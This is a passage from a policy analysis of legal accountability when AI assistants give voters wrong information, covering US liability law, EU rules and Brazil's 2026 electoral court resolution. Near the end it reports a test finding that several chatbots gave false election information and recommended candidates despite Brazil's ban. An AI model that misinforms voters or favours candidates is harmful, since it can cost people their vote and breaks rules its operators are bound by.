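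Even without Section 230, the voter would probably lose. American courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for factual mistakes. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had sued a publisher after relying on its mushroom guide and needing liver transplants. Claims over careless misinformation also usually require a financial loss, and a lost vote has no monetary value. Warning users about errors can also help the provider's defense. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case, partly because ChatGPT had warned users that it could be wrong.

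A provider's own promises may be easier to enforce, because consumer protection laws forbid deceptive claims about products. If a company advertised that its voting answers came from live official data while knowing that many came from the model's training, a regulator might act without having to prove that a particular person lost their vote. However, this approach gives companies a reason to promise little.

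The Constitution limits how much further lawmakers could go. In 2018, the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. An AI assistant's mistakes are rarely intentional, so a law that punished every wrong answer would be harder to defend in court. Courts also haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects AI-generated answers.

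A law that made assistants link to a state website could be challenged as compelled speech. Courts are most willing to accept required notices that are factual, uncontroversial and about a company's own product. In 2018, the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to a California law requiring them to post notices about state services, including abortion. A link to a polling place lookup is far less controversial, but it would also advertise a service that isn't the company's own.

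Mandatory reporting may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A state could avoid most of these problems by publishing good data and testing assistants itself, since neither requires a company to say anything. It could also make informal requests to providers, although *Murthy v. Missouri* did not settle when such a request becomes unlawful pressure.

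### What a misinformed voter can still do

Most voters are best helped by fixing the problem before the polls close. Someone at the wrong polling place can go to the right one. Federal law guarantees a provisional ballot to voters whose names are missing from the list if they declare that they are registered and eligible, although some states won't count one cast in the wrong precinct. Someone who has missed the registration deadline can still register and vote in states with same-day registration, but elsewhere they usually can't vote in that election.

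A voter who mailed a ballot too late should call the election office at once, because some states let people in this position vote in person or cast a provisional ballot. The voter should also keep a screenshot of the assistant's answer, which can help officials find out whether other voters got the same wrong date, though it won't make the late ballot count.

Voters sometimes have a stronger claim when officials mislead them. In 1978, a federal appeals court upheld an order for a new primary in Providence, Rhode Island, where officials had issued absentee ballots that the state's highest court later threw out. A company's chatbot has no official standing, but wrong advice from an election office's own assistant might count as official advice, which is another reason for offices to be careful about what they let it answer.

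### The European Union

The EU regulates risks to elections more directly than the United States does, but its rules are not well suited to AI assistants. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce those risks. These duties apply to services with more than 45 million EU users once the European Commission has designated them.

Stanusch and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act deals mainly with content that users supply, whereas a chatbot writes its own. They count Microsoft's Copilot as part of a very large search engine because Microsoft built it into Bing. A separate chatbot doesn't have the same duties unless the Commission designates it, however many users it has. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation.

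In its April 2024 election guidelines, the European Commission comes close to asking companies to defer to election authorities. It recommends that generative AI features rely on sources such as official information from those authorities, represent their sources accurately and warn users about possible errors. The guidelines aren't binding, but a designated company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own measures work equally well. A company that breaches the Digital Services Act itself can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither the guidelines nor the act sets a maximum error rate for voting information.

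The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds little. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence how people vote, but an assistant that gives a polling place's opening hours isn't intended to do that.

Europeans who miss the chance to vote because of a wrong answer would also struggle to get compensation. A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost vote. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

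### Brazil

Brazil has written election rules specifically for AI assistants, but they mostly concern candidates. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both runs elections and settles disputes about them. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), adopted on March 2, bars AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. It also requires internet companies to write compliance plans with measurable indicators.

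In an order of July 27, TSE (2026) set out what the plans must contain. Companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil had to file their plans by August 16, seven weeks before the first round of voting, and give deadlines and expected results for each measure. The court does not accept a company's own word as proof of compliance and can order a technical audit. It also publicly names companies that fail to file and can demand the missing information from them.

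American auditors have no comparable powers. But the order's section on AI assistants covers political favouritism, sexual content and political violence against women, attempts to get around safeguards, and labels on synthetic content. It doesn't require assistants to give correct voting dates or places.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) reflects that gap. In the section on reliable election information, OpenAI promises live vote counts from The Associated Press and web searches with links to sources, but sets no accuracy target for questions about how to vote. It also writes that guaranteeing error-free answers is incompatible with the nature of AI models. That is fair, but a company can still commit to a maximum error rate or a time limit for corrections. This should be easier in Brazil than in the United States, since one Brazilian court sets the voting instructions for the whole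 country.

It was unclear from the start how the court would enforce its ban on recommending candidates. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that the rule names no specific sanctions. The court could impose a daily fine, but the rule sets no amount, and a company could challenge the fine.

In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the lawyer Fernando Neisser explains that Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) can't create new penalties by resolution. The TSE had worked with social media companies under formal agreements since 2018, but had no such relationship with OpenAI. Its agreements for 2026 include a memorandum of understanding with Google's Brazilian subsidiary.

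A test published in August suggests the ban was not working well. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates. The recommendations would break the March resolution. But the OECD's AI-generated summary gives no error rates and doesn't separate claims about candidates from answers about voting procedure, so it is weak evidence on how often the chatbots gave Brazilians the wrong date or address for voting.

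The companies' written policies had weaknesses too. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* describes a review of them, signed by 66 organisations, that found significant gaps in how the main platforms protect elections. The review covered five AI products, including ChatGPT and Grok. X's compliance plan, dated August 16, covers Grok as well as its social network (X, 2026).

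The court could fill the gap on voting procedure without building a new system. It could require companies to report in each plan how many test questions about voting their assistant answered correctly and how long they took to fix confirmed mistakes. The court already publishes the right answers, and it could use its audit power to check the companies' figures.
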